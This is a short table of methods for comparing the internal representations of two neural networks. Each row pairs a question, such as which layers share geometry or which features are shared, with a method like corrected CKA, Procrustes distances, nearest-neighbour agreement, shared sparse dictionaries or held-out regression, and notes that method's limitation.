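| On which inputs do the networks agree? | Distances from the Procrustes consensus | Agreement may reflect only large components |
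| Which layers of two networks have similar geometry? | CKA, corrected for chance | Finds no directions |
| Do the networks agree on which inputs are close together? | Nearest-neighbour agreement | Finds no directions |
| Which individual features do the networks share? | Shared sparse dictionary | The training method affects the answer |
| How well can one network's activations predict another's? | Held-out regression in each direction | The two directions can differ |
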